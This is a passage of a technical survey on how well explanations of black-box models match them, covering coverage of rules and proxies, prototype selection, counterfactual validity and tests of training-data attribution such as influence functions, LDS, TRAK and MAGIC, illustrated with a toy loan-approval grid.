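A rule with 5% coverage describes little of the model, but a set of such rules may describe much more. Ribeiro and colleagues choose anchors one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most cases not already covered. For a model that predicts rearrest, a single random anchor covered 4.8% of test cases on average, while ten anchors chosen this way let simulated users predict the model's output for about half.

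Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, apply the idea to any local explanation that can make predictions, including linear surrogates. Their method, ExplainReduce, starts with several hundred local models g₁, g₂ and so on, and calculates the loss of each on every training input. It then picks a small set S of them, which they call proxies. The coverage of S is the share of inputs x for which

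min ℓ(gᵢ(x), f(x)) ≤ ε, with the minimum over the models in S,

where ℓ is the loss and ε the largest error the user will tolerate. They call the average loss "fidelity", so a lower fidelity is better.

Finding the best set of k proxies is too slow in general, so ExplainReduce repeatedly adds the model that improves coverage most. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. At each step, adding all k models from the best set would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The model ExplainReduce adds closes at least as much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 37%. Other versions reduce the average loss, or balance loss and coverage, with similar guarantees.

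In tests on 12 datasets, about five proxies often matched the average loss of 500 local explanations on new inputs, and sometimes had a lower one. Using more than five helped little. The balanced version also matched or beat the other methods for combining explanations in nearly every comparison. On the census data, a single linear model for all inputs had a lower average loss on new inputs than the full set of local explanations. But the linear model was within the error tolerance for only about 60% of the training inputs, so the local models had better coverage.

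Coverage means less for a proxy than for a rule. A rule's conditions determine where it applies, but a proxy covers an input if its prediction turns out to be close to the black box's. On the loan grid, the two proxies "approve everyone" and "reject everyone" would together have a coverage of 100% and a loss of zero, because one of them matches the black box on each applicant, but they wouldn't explain its decisions without a way to tell which proxy to use.

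For each new input, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the nearest training input and use the proxy that fits it best. Their test results are therefore a fair measure of the proxies together with this lookup. Someone who sees only the five proxies does not have the lookup, so they cannot predict the black box as accurately.

### Overlaps, conflicts and gaps

Rules that overlap do no harm if they predict the same output. If two rules A and B conflict, at least one of them is wrong about every input in the overlap. The overlap can therefore be no larger than the two rules' errors combined:

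P(both apply) ≤ coverage(A)(1 − precision(A)) + coverage(B)(1 − precision(B)).

Two conflicting rules that each have 95% precision and 20% coverage can overlap on at most 2% of inputs. This supports the view of Ribeiro and his co-authors that conflicts between anchors are unlikely, provided both precisions refer to the same distribution.

Conflicts are more common among weaker rules, and ranking the rules may not resolve them. "Income of 10, approve" has a precision of 70% on the loan grid. It conflicts with "debt of at least 9, reject" over two applicants. The black box approves the one with a debt of 9 and rejects the one with a debt of 10, so whichever rule ranks higher will be wrong about one of them. When Seppäläinen and his co-authors tested sets of if-then rules, they used the most accurate rule that applied. Ribeiro and his co-authors would instead alert the user to the conflict and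 perhaps raise the precision threshold.

Gaps are a bigger problem than overlap on the grid, since the two rules from the start of this section never overlap. Together they cover 35 applicants and are right about 30 of them (86%), but they leave 65 without a prediction. Rejecting those 65 by default is right for 36 of them, so coverage rises to 100% and precision falls to 66%. ExplainReduce also fills every gap, since each new input has a nearest training input, however far away. The ExplainReduce paper suggests treating an input that no proxy fits as a possible outlier, but checking the fit requires querying the black box.

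It can be better for an explanation to leave some inputs uncovered. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs, but only when they were very confident. On the census data, students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases and were right about 68% of those. Students who had seen one anchor made predictions for only 43% of cases and were right every time. After a second explanation, anchors lost this advantage in precision on the census data (87% against 90% for LIME), but they were well ahead on the rearrest data (96% against 73%).

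## Prototypes and representativeness

Unlike a rule, a prototype comes with no conditions, so readers have to judge which other cases it stands for. Researchers want prototypes to be representative, but a prototype can represent the data, if many cases resemble it, or the black box's behaviour, if the black box treats many similar cases the same way. The best-known method for choosing prototypes is designed only to represent the data.

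### How MMD-critic chooses examples

Kim and colleagues designed this method, MMD-critic, for someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what they are like. It looks for a small set of prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the whole dataset, and it measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take any function that assigns a number to each case, and compare its average over the dataset with its average over the prototypes. The MMD is the largest gap that any function from a chosen family of smooth functions can produce. For n cases x and m prototypes z, its square is

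MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Here k is a kernel, which measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which is fixed. Of the other two, one lowers the MMD when prototypes resemble many cases, and the other raises it when they resemble each other. MMD-critic starts with no prototypes and keeps adding the case that lowers the MMD most, until it has as many as the user wants.

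Suppose 100 people applied to the bank last year, in clusters of 60, 30 and 10. For simplicity, let k be 1 for two people in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum, over the clusters, of the squared difference between a cluster's share of the applicants and its share of the prototypes. The first prototype comes from the largest cluster, giving an MMD² of 0.26. The second comes from the middle cluster, which lowers MMD² to 0.06, and the third comes from the largest again, which lowers it to 0.016. Taking the third from the smallest cluster would have raised MMD² to 0.127.

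| Cluster | Share of applicants | Share of the three prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income near 3, debt near 8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Income near 8, debt near 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Income 9 or 10, debt 1 or 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the values of what statisticians call the witness function,

w(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ),

which is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. MMD-critic picks as criticisms the cases where w is furthest from zero in either direction, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from each other. In this example, the first criticism comes from the smallest cluster.

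Kim and colleagues prove that adding prototypes one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of their objective (a constant minus MMD²) if the kernel meets very strict conditions. With 100 cases, these require the similarity between any two different cases to be less than about a millionth of a case's similarity to itself. Under such a kernel, all sets of three prototypes have almost the same MMD, and the guarantee is of little help with the wider kernels that make the method useful.

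### Typical data and typical decisions

None of these formulas includes the black box f, so MMD-critic would select the same prototypes and criticisms if the bank reversed every decision. The criticism in the example happens to be one of the bank's odd rejections, but MMD-critic picked it because few such people applied. If 60 had applied, MMD-critic would have picked one of them as the first prototype.

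The results are therefore easy to misread as facts about a model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and concluded that most of its planes are in the sky and shaped like passenger aircraft. This finding may be a useful warning to anyone training a classifier on CIFAR, but it does not show whether a particular classifier relies on the sky.

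The tests of MMD-critic were also about data. Kim and colleagues used the prototypes to classify handwritten digits and compared the results with the true digits, which measures accuracy rather than fidelity to a model. They also asked four people to assign photographs of animals to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. Participants were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms of each group, 75% with prototypes alone, and about 55% with either random examples or all the images. Results from four people are weak evidence even about learning categories, and none of the participants had to predict a classifier's output. Kim and colleagues listed evaluating machine-learning models, using kernels that depend on the model, as future work.

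A developer can make prototypes reflect the black box by choosing them separately from the cases it approves and the cases it rejects, or by counting two cases as similar when the black box processes them similarly. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) instead selected images by how an image classifier reacted to small changes designed to fool it. Images that the classifier still got right after ten such changes became prototypes, and images that it got wrong after one became criticisms. In a test, human participants averaged 57% with these examples and 51% with MMD-critic's. Each figure has an uncertainty of about three percentage points, so the advantage is only suggestive. Adding criticisms to MMD-critic's prototypes did not help in this test, since participants averaged 53% with the prototypes alone.

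### Non-representativeness and diversity

In 2020, when Markus and colleagues could find no fidelity metric for examples, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed one that does involve the black box. To explain a prediction y\* with a set E of N examples, they compute

non-representativeness = (1/N) Σ ℓ(y\*, f(x)), summed over the examples x in E,

where ℓ is a loss. It is zero if the black box gives every example the output being explained. They pair it with a measure of how varied the examples are,

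diversity = (1/2N) Σ d(x, x′), summed over all ordered pairs of different examples,

where d is a distance between inputs. This is (N − 1)/2 times the average distance between two examples, so diversity grows with the number of examples. Twelve examples have 2.2 times the diversity of six that are equally far apart on average. Comparisons are therefore fair only between sets of the same size.

The measures were tested on a neural network trained to recognise rotated handwritten digits with 92% accuracy on test images. Three methods were used to select six prototypes for each of the ten digits. K-medoids picks the cases that minimise the total distance from every case to its nearest prototype. The other two were MMD-critic and its successor ProtoDash, which also gives each prototype a weight.

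| Method | Non-representativeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.04 | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 11.01 |

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not state which loss they used. It is very unlikely to have been a count of mismatches, because an average of 0.70 would mean that a network with 92% accuracy misclassified 42 of ProtoDash's 60 prototypes. If it was cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the class), an average of 0.70 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.50, and 0.04 to about 0.96. But very different sets can have the same average. For example, five prototypes whose class gets a probability of 100% and one whose class gets 1.5% also average 0.70.

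They interpret the scores as a trade-off between faithfulness and generality. K-medoids has the most representative prototypes, so the rules a reader might infer from them should be the most faithful, but those rules will not generalise because the prototypes have low diversity. For example, its prototypes for the digit 4 suggest that a 4 has an open top and a thin stroke, but one of MMD-critic's prototypes has a closed top. They recommend K-medoids for faithful explanations and ProtoDash for general ones.

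The measure does not fully support the first half of this interpretation. Non-representativeness checks the network's output on the six prototypes, but a rule such as "open top and thin stroke means 4" applies to every digit with those features. Testing whether the rule is faithful would require collecting other digits with open tops and thin strokes and checking how the network classifies them. The share classified as 4 is the rule's precision, which can be low even if all six prototypes are perfect.

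Diversity does not always come at the expense of representativeness either. On the loan grid, the applicants (2, 1) and (10, 9), with income given first, are at opposite ends of the approved region. As an explanation of approvals, they have a diversity of 5.7 and a non-representativeness of zero. The neighbours (8, 3) and (8, 4) also have a non-representativeness of zero, but their diversity is only 0.5. In the digit experiment, the more varied sets probably scored worse because they contained unusual digits that the network was less certain about. That experiment compared only three selection methods on one network, so it cannot show that more varied sets generally score worse.

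A high non-representativeness score can even be a sign of useful examples. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez inferred from ProtoDash's prototypes that the network may confuse 7 with 2 and 4 with 5. An image of a 7 that the network classifies as a 2 is misleading if the explanation presents it as a typical "7", but accurate and informative if the caption says that the network classifies it as a 2.

A low score is easy to get. Six copies of the applicant (8, 3) have a non-representativeness of zero as an explanation of any approval, because the bank approves (8, 3) every time. Their diversity would also be zero, which exposes the copying, but six slightly different applicants would be hardly more informative. The formula also uses nothing about the person who asked for the explanation except the output they received. If the bank shows the rejected applicant (10, 1) a "typical rejection" with an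 income of 3 and a debt of 8, the score is again zero, though the two applicants have only the result in common.

### Predicting from the nearest prototype

Researchers can also turn the prototypes into a surrogate that gives each input the label of its nearest prototype. They then measure its disagreement rate with the black box, as for any other surrogate.

On the loan grid, the approved applicant (8, 3) and the rejected applicant (3, 8) reproduce the one-line rule if we measure straight-line distance and count ties as rejections. Their disagreement rate is therefore 4%, although their non-representativeness is zero.

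Adding the rejected applicant (10, 1) as a prototype corrects most of the errors. Applicants whose income exceeds their debt by more than 7 are closer to it than to (8, 3), and they include three of the four exceptions. The fourth exception, (9, 2), is equally far from both prototypes, as are (8, 1) and (10, 3), whom the bank approves. If these three ties count as approvals, only (9, 2) is misclassified and the disagreement rate is 1%. Counting them as rejections would make the rate 2%.

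An extra prototype can also do harm. The bank does reject the applicant (9, 9), but adding that applicant instead of (10, 1) turns eight correct approvals into errors, because applicants such as (10, 7) are closer to (9, 9) than to (8, 3).

| Prototypes | Non-representativeness | Diversity of the rejected examples | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) approved, (3, 8) rejected | 0 | 0 | 4% |
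| The same and (10, 1) rejected | 0 | 4.9 | 1% |
| The same and (9, 9) rejected instead | 0 | 3.0 | 12% |
| Six copies of (8, 3) approved | 0 | – | 59% |

Non-representativeness is the same in every row because every label is true. The disagreement rate depends on what the labels imply about everyone else.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, use this test on random forests trained on six tabular datasets. They count two cases as close if they often end up in the same leaves of the forest's trees. With a method that picks the same number of prototypes for each class, the nearest prototype's label matched the forest's prediction on 80% to 100% of held-out cases. On every dataset, this agreement was higher than that of all three standard surrogates they tested, including a decision tree. Agreement depended considerably on how they chose the prototypes. On apple-quality data,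 it was 93% with this method and 79% with the two others they tried. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Karolczak and Stefanowski chose the settings that gave the highest agreement on the same test cases.

The agreement also depends on a distance computed from inside the forest, so someone who sees only the prototypes cannot tell which one is nearest. At the extreme, a developer could define two applicants as close whenever the black box gives them the same output. One approved and one rejected prototype would then reproduce any lender's decisions perfectly, but finding the nearest prototype would require already knowing the decision. Distance based on a forest's leaves has the same problem to a lesser degree. Karolczak and Stefanowski help the reader by highlighting the features that matter most for both the input and its prototype, such as a diabetes patient's glucose level.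 They have not yet tested whether this improves people's understanding, and the agreement rate does not measure whether the highlighted features are the right ones.

### Coverage by examples

The nearest prototype may be far away. An applicant may reasonably object to an explanation that compares them with someone quite different, so it is worth measuring how many inputs have a prototype that is similar enough. For prototypes z₁, z₂ and so on, this coverage is

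coverage = P(min D(x, zⱼ) ≤ r), with the minimum over the prototypes,

where D is a distance and r is the largest distance that still counts as similar. The result depends heavily on both. The table uses the prototypes (8, 3) and (3, 8) with r = 2 throughout and changes only the distance.

| Distance between two applicants | Applicants covered | Covered applicants with the same output as their prototype |
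|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 26 | 25 (96%) |
| The larger of the differences in income and debt | 50 | 46 (92%) |
| Difference in income only | 100 | 71 (71%) |

Ignoring debt makes everyone similar to one of the two prototypes, so coverage is complete, but the prototypes become a poor guide to the bank's decisions. High coverage means little without the share of covered inputs that get the same output as their prototype. Raising r has a similar effect to changing the distance. With straight-line distance, raising r to 3 increases coverage from 26% to 54%.

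Some methods use such a radius to choose prototypes. ProtoSelect, for example, treats every case within a fixed distance of a prototype as part of its neighbourhood. The software company Seldon warns in its documentation that the results are sensitive to both the radius and the similarity measure.

Recent work on neural networks with built-in prototypes has produced many more measures. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses 22, of which 13 are new to the field. Measures with the same name can differ. In *Diverse by Design* (2026), "coverage" is an F1 score that combines the share of prototypes that capture a meaningful part of an object with the share of parts that at least one prototype captures. A network could score well on this without its prototypes resembling most inputs.

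In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) measure both agreement and coverage. Their "correctness" is the share of inputs for which the network gives the same output as for the input's prototype. Their "input completeness" divides the data into clusters and counts those with a prototype closer to the centre than the cluster's members are on average. They tested ten networks on recordings of heartbeats, with four prototypes each. Three of the networks scored 1.00 for correctness and 0.00 for input completeness. In these three, the prototypes always had the same output as the inputs they represented, but none was close enough to the centre of a cluster to be typical of the data.

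Monke and colleagues also average nine such measures into a total score, which can hide the difference between a false explanation and an unusual one. One of the three networks with perfect correctness has a total of 0.59, lower than the 0.65 of a network whose prototypes have the wrong output for 31% of the recordings.

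## Counterfactuals and influential training cases

A bank could explain a rejected loan application with a counterfactual or an influential training case. The counterfactual might be that the black box would have approved the applicant with a debt of 8 instead of 9. The bank can check this with one query, because it only has to give the existing black box a different input. The influential training case might be a past borrower whose default, once in the training data, made the black box more likely to reject similar applicants. This is a claim about the black box the bank would have if it had trained without that borrower, so checking it takes at least one retraining.

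### Validity

A counterfactual is valid if the black box gives it the output that the explanation promises. For N counterfactuals e₁, e₂ and so on,

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(eⱼ) = c],

where c is the promised output and the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it doesn't.

On the loan grid, the black box rejects the applicant (9, 2). It would approve the same person with an income of 8 or with a debt of 3. Both counterfactuals are valid, and they reveal the odd corner of the grid. The one-line surrogate yields no such counterfactual for this applicant because it already predicts approval.

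A valid counterfactual matches the model exactly, but only on the inputs it covers. If the 

model rejects (9, 2) and approves (8, 2), the applicant knows only two of its 100 outputs. An applicant who concludes that lower incomes are better in general will be wrong about most of the grid.

Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the usual way to find a counterfactual for an input x, which is to pick the input e with the lowest penalty among those where f(e) ≠ f(x). The penalty is usually the distance from x. Any method that queries the black box to enforce this condition has perfect validity whenever it finds a counterfactual. Other methods minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a term for the black box's score. They can return a close input that doesn't change the decision, so their results need checking afterwards.

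### Valid but useless

People want many things from a counterfactual besides validity. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2024 survey with 66 metrics for counterfactuals alone. Closeness is how little the input changes overall, and sparsity is how few features change. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real cases and actionable if the person could bring it about. Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals, as it does to a set of prototypes.

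These aims conflict. The table shows four changes that the rejected applicant (3, 8) might consider.

| Change | New applicant | Valid? | Straight-line distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 3, debt down 3 | (6, 5) | Yes | 4.2 | 2 |
| Debt down 6 | (3, 2) | Yes | 6.0 | 1 |
| Income up 6 | (9, 8) | Yes | 6.0 | 1 |
| Income up 6, debt down 6 | (9, 2) | No | 8.5 | 2 |

The closest valid counterfactual changes both features, and the sparse ones are further away. Laugel and colleagues note that it is usually impossible to satisfy every criterion at once, and that researchers rarely justify how they combine the criteria. They see this as a reason to offer people several different counterfactuals instead of one. None of these qualities makes up for a lack of validity, because a suggestion that leaves the applicant rejected is false even if it is close, plausible and actionable.

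The last row of the table shows how advice from a surrogate can fail. The surrogate's one-line rule makes (9, 2) the safest of the four, because income exceeds debt by the widest margin, but the black box rejects it. The rejected applicant (9, 9) can be misled in the same way. The surrogate implies that any debt below 9 will do, but the black box rejects debts of 1 and 2, so only six of the eight suggested debts are valid (75%). The surrogate disagrees with the black box about only 4% of all applicants, but its advice sends people towards the corner where it is wrong. LEAF's prescriptivity would miss the problem because it tests only one point. Querying the black box on every counterfactual before showing it to anyone fixes the problem with little extra computation.

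### Influence functions

The influence calculation that Koh and Liang use in place of retraining comes down to one formula. If the training set has n cases, deleting a case z changes the loss on the input x by about

(1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which describes how z affects the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the other cases limit that effect. Multiplying by ∇L(x) converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on x. A positive result means that the model would do worse on x without z.

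A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the model predicts the average of its training outcomes for everyone, and these outcomes are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. The average is 5. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the last case is 5 − 11 = −6, so the formula estimates that deleting this case changes the average by −6/5 = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the average of the other four is 3.5. With n cases, the estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true change, so the error hardly matters when there are thousands of cases.

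The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't.

### Retraining without one case

Leave-one-out retraining directly tests an influence estimate by deleting one training case, training the model again and checking whether the loss changes as predicted. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits, using the 500 most influential of 55,000 training images. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

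That second result came from favourable conditions. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and retraining continued from the trained network instead of starting from scratch. Testing only the most influential cases also makes a high correlation easier to get, since their effects are larger relative to the noise.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) used larger networks and deleted 20 random training cases for each. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the true change in test loss.

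| Network | Retrained from the original starting point | Retrained from the finished network | Altered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, the figures in the last column are distinguishable from zero, but most of those in the first two columns are not. The altered question is which network would fit the deleted case worse while staying close to the finished network in its parameters and its predictions on the training data.

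Influence functions' estimates can differ from the results of retraining for three reasons. They describe small changes around the finished network, whereas a network trained from scratch may end up with quite different parameters. In practice they include a damping term, which holds the parameters near their current values. And developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer. Errors in the approximation itself were much smaller than these three effects.

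Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question, rather than being fragile as earlier critics had argued. This is a fair defence when the functions are used to find mislabelled data. It helps the bank less, because the bank's explanation is that the model would have treated the applicant differently if it had not been trained on a certain borrower's data. The influence score is poor evidence for that claim in these networks.

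### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting one case from a large dataset usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to measure. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test that changes much more of the data. An attribution method gives every training case i a score τᵢ for its importance to the output on x. The predicted output after training on a subset S is the sum of the scores in it,

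g(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over the cases i in S.

Adding up the attribution scores of the cases in a training subset gives a prediction of the output of a model trained on that subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs, taken over random subsets of equal size. For example, a bank might have four past borrowers with scores a = 3, b = 1, c = −1 and d = −2, and train a separate model on each pair.

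| Training subset | Sum of scores | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 0.9 |
| a, c | 2 | 0.8 |
| a, d | 1 | 0.4 |
| b, c | 0 | 0.6 |
| b, d | −1 | 0.3 |
| c, d | −3 | 0.1 |

Only the two middle rows are in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.94. It would still be 0.94 if every score were a thousand times as large. A high LDS therefore supports claims about which training sets favour the applicant more, but not claims about how much difference a borrower made.

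Adding up scores also ignores interactions. Suppose borrowers a and b are near-duplicates, as are c and d, and the model approves the applicant only if it was trained on at least one borrower of each kind. Four of the six possible training pairs lead to approval. Each borrower belongs to two of those four, so all the borrowers should get the same score. Adding the scores then gives the same prediction for every pair, even though two pairs don't lead to approval. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that very different responses to training subsets can share the same set of scores.

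Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each and averaged the LDS over 2,000 test inputs. Their method, TRAK, treats a network as a logistic regression on its gradients and averages over several trained networks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, TRAK scored about 0.36 out of a possible 1 using 100 networks. Earlier methods that needed similar computation scored much lower.

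### How much of the error is noise?

A method cannot score 1 on such a test even if its predictions are perfect. Two networks trained on the same data differ because of their random starting values and the order of the data, and no attribution to training cases can predict that difference. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much it lowers the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

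measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of models trained on each subset, and λ is the variance due to random training divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The last two columns apply the formula to a perfect method, using their median estimates of λ.

| Task | λ | Highest score with one model per subset | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
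| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 (language modelling) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The language models varied less, probably because they started from a pretrained network, while the photograph classifiers started from random values. Without the noise, TRAK's score of 0.36 on CIFAR-10 would be roughly 0.46, so noise accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The usual remedy is to train more models, which takes a lot of computation. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), tests of this kind typically require hundreds or even thousands of retrainings. Vary and colleagues instead train two models per subset, estimate the noise from the difference between them and correct the score. The corrected score reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They trained 12,000 networks to check this on CIFAR-10.

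### One model or a training procedure

Averaging over many models removes the noise but changes the subject. The average describes what the bank's training procedure tends to produce, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know about the model that rejected them. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a prediction f̂ about a retrained model's output f into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

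A better attribution method can reduce the first part. Fixing the starting values and the order of the data removes the second part, the training noise. Retraining on the same training set then always gives the same result, so the claim about the applicant's own model is either true or false.

MAGIC estimates how removing training cases would change a model's output by working backwards through every training step and computing the exact derivative of the output with respect to each case's weight. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the CIFAR-10 training data, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. These figures can't be compared with TRAK's 0.36, because that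 test removed half the data and averaged over training runs.

This is strong evidence that influence estimates can be right about a particular neural network. But the method needs the full record of training, and the training must be smooth, meaning that small changes to the data weights have well-behaved effects. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that a quantity in the calculation can overflow over a full run. The result may also apply to only one run. If deleting a borrower from the training data reverses the decision with one random starting point but not with others, that borrower is only partly responsible for the decision.

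Even error-free calculations of influence can disagree if they define influence differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to compute influence accurately. The ranking of training cases depended on whether they measured the loss or the model's raw score for a class, and on whether they removed a case or gave it more weight. The ranking after one extra training step was almost unrelated to the ranking after training to convergence. Anyone who describes a case as "influential" in an explanation should therefore specify what was changed and what was measured.

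### Cheaper tests

The brittleness test, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses alongside the LDS, counts how many of the top-ranked training cases one has to remove before the prediction flips. This is closer than the LDS to what an applicant cares about. Koh and Liang tried something similar by altering cases instead of removing them. In a dog-versus-fish classifier where only the last layer was retrained, an invisible change to one of 1,800 training images was enough to flip 335 of 591 correct predictions (57%).

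Retraining a large language model repeatedly usually takes too much compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes an alternative, retrieval benchmarks, which check whether an attribution method ranks known supporting documents first. But a document can state a fact without being the reason the model reproduces it. On one such benchmark, Park and colleagues found that TRAK did worse than BM25, a standard search method based on shared words. Yet retraining without the documents TRAK had picked lowered the model's accuracy on the facts more than retraining without the documents the benchmark labeled correct.

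Another shortcut is to train the finished model slightly further on the selected documents and see how its output changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses such a test, called the tail-patch score, and also checks it against retraining from scratch. Random documents scored lowest, as expected.

### Scoring a handful of examples

Most of these tests assess scores for the whole training set, but a person can read only a few documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, published in January, score the selection itself. Their idea is that good examples should, in combination, push the model in the same direction as the output they explain. If G is the loss gradient for that output and the columns of A are the gradients of the k selected documents, then

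selection relevance = E‖G‖² / E‖G − At‖².

The weights t cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Schoenegger and Roth report the ratio of the gradient's squared length to the squared error in decibels (ten times the ratio's base-10 logarithm). At 0 dB the examples do no better than estimating the gradient as zero, and at 20 dB the squared error is a hundredth of the gradient's squared length.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a set of instructions and answers, then explained 1,000 test cases with documents from a pool of about 86,600. DataInf and LESS ranked the documents by gradient-based influence estimates, and BM25 ranked them by shared words. From each ranking, they selected 1, 5, 10 or 25 documents. They took the top or bottom of the ranking, used two existing methods that favour diversity, or used a new method that balances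 influence against coverage, which is how well the selection represents the 100 top-ranked documents. The table gives results for selections of ten documents.

| Selection | DataInf and LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential (for BM25, most shared words) | −22.9 and −22.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| New method, equal weight on influence and coverage | −20.3 and −20.2 dB | 30.0 dB |
| Random documents | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
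| Least influential (for BM25, fewest shared words) | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

With the gradient-based rankings, the most influential documents did far worse than random ones. With the new method, they did about 2 dB better but still far worse than random. Only the least influential documents beat random selection, and this also held when the researchers combined the results for all four selection sizes.

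Schoenegger and Roth argue that this makes sense for explanations meant to support a prediction, because removing the least influential documents would disturb it least. Another possible explanation is that the score penalizes long gradients. Since the weights must add up to 1, the method cannot give every document in an unsuitable set a weight of zero. An error of −22 dB is possible only if the combined gradient is many times longer than the one it should match. Documents with gradients close to zero score about 0 dB whatever they contain, so the least influential documents may have beaten random ones by contributing almost nothing. Without the constraints, an exact fit could never fall below 0 dB, but Schoenegger and Roth saw no substantial differences in the final rankings in preliminary tests with other constraints.

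To compare the score with the effect of further training, they also trained each model for one step on the selected documents and measured how much more likely this made the original output than a step on random documents did. The correlation between this difference and selection relevance was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among those above 0 dB. They take this as a sign that the score is informative once it is high enough.

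Above 0 dB, the correlation differed by method. It was between 0.48 and 0.53 for BM25, depending on the model, but negative for DataInf and LESS on all three models (−0.06 to −0.42). These results therefore support the score for documents chosen by shared words, but not for those chosen by estimated influence, which are meant to show where a prediction came from. Schoenegger and Roth treat relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Their check also adds documents to a finished model, so it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had never seen them.

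## Matching outputs and matching reasons

Suppose the bank in the loan grid also records each applicant's taxable income t, which has always equalled income i. The black box does not use t. A surrogate copies the black box's rule, including the four exceptions, but uses t wherever the black box uses i. Its disagreement rate is zero across all the applicants the bank has seen, but it is wrong about what the decisions depend on. If someone applies with an income of 8, a taxable income of 3 and a debt of 5, the black box approves the loan and the surrogate rejects it. If all 1,000 combinations of the three numbers were equally likely, the two would disagree on 370 of them.

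External fidelity is agreement between an explanation's outputs and those of the model it explains, and internal fidelity is agreement in the basis for those outputs. According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris were the first to distinguish the two, in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (2019).

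The "basis" of an output can mean the features it depends on and how it depends on them, or it can mean the calculation that produces it. Anyone who can query the black box can investigate the features by changing income while keeping taxable income fixed. But no query could show whether the black box compares income with debt or looks up each answer in a stored table, if both methods give the same output for every possible input. An applicant mostly needs to know about the features, but an engineer repairing the black box also needs to know about the calculation.

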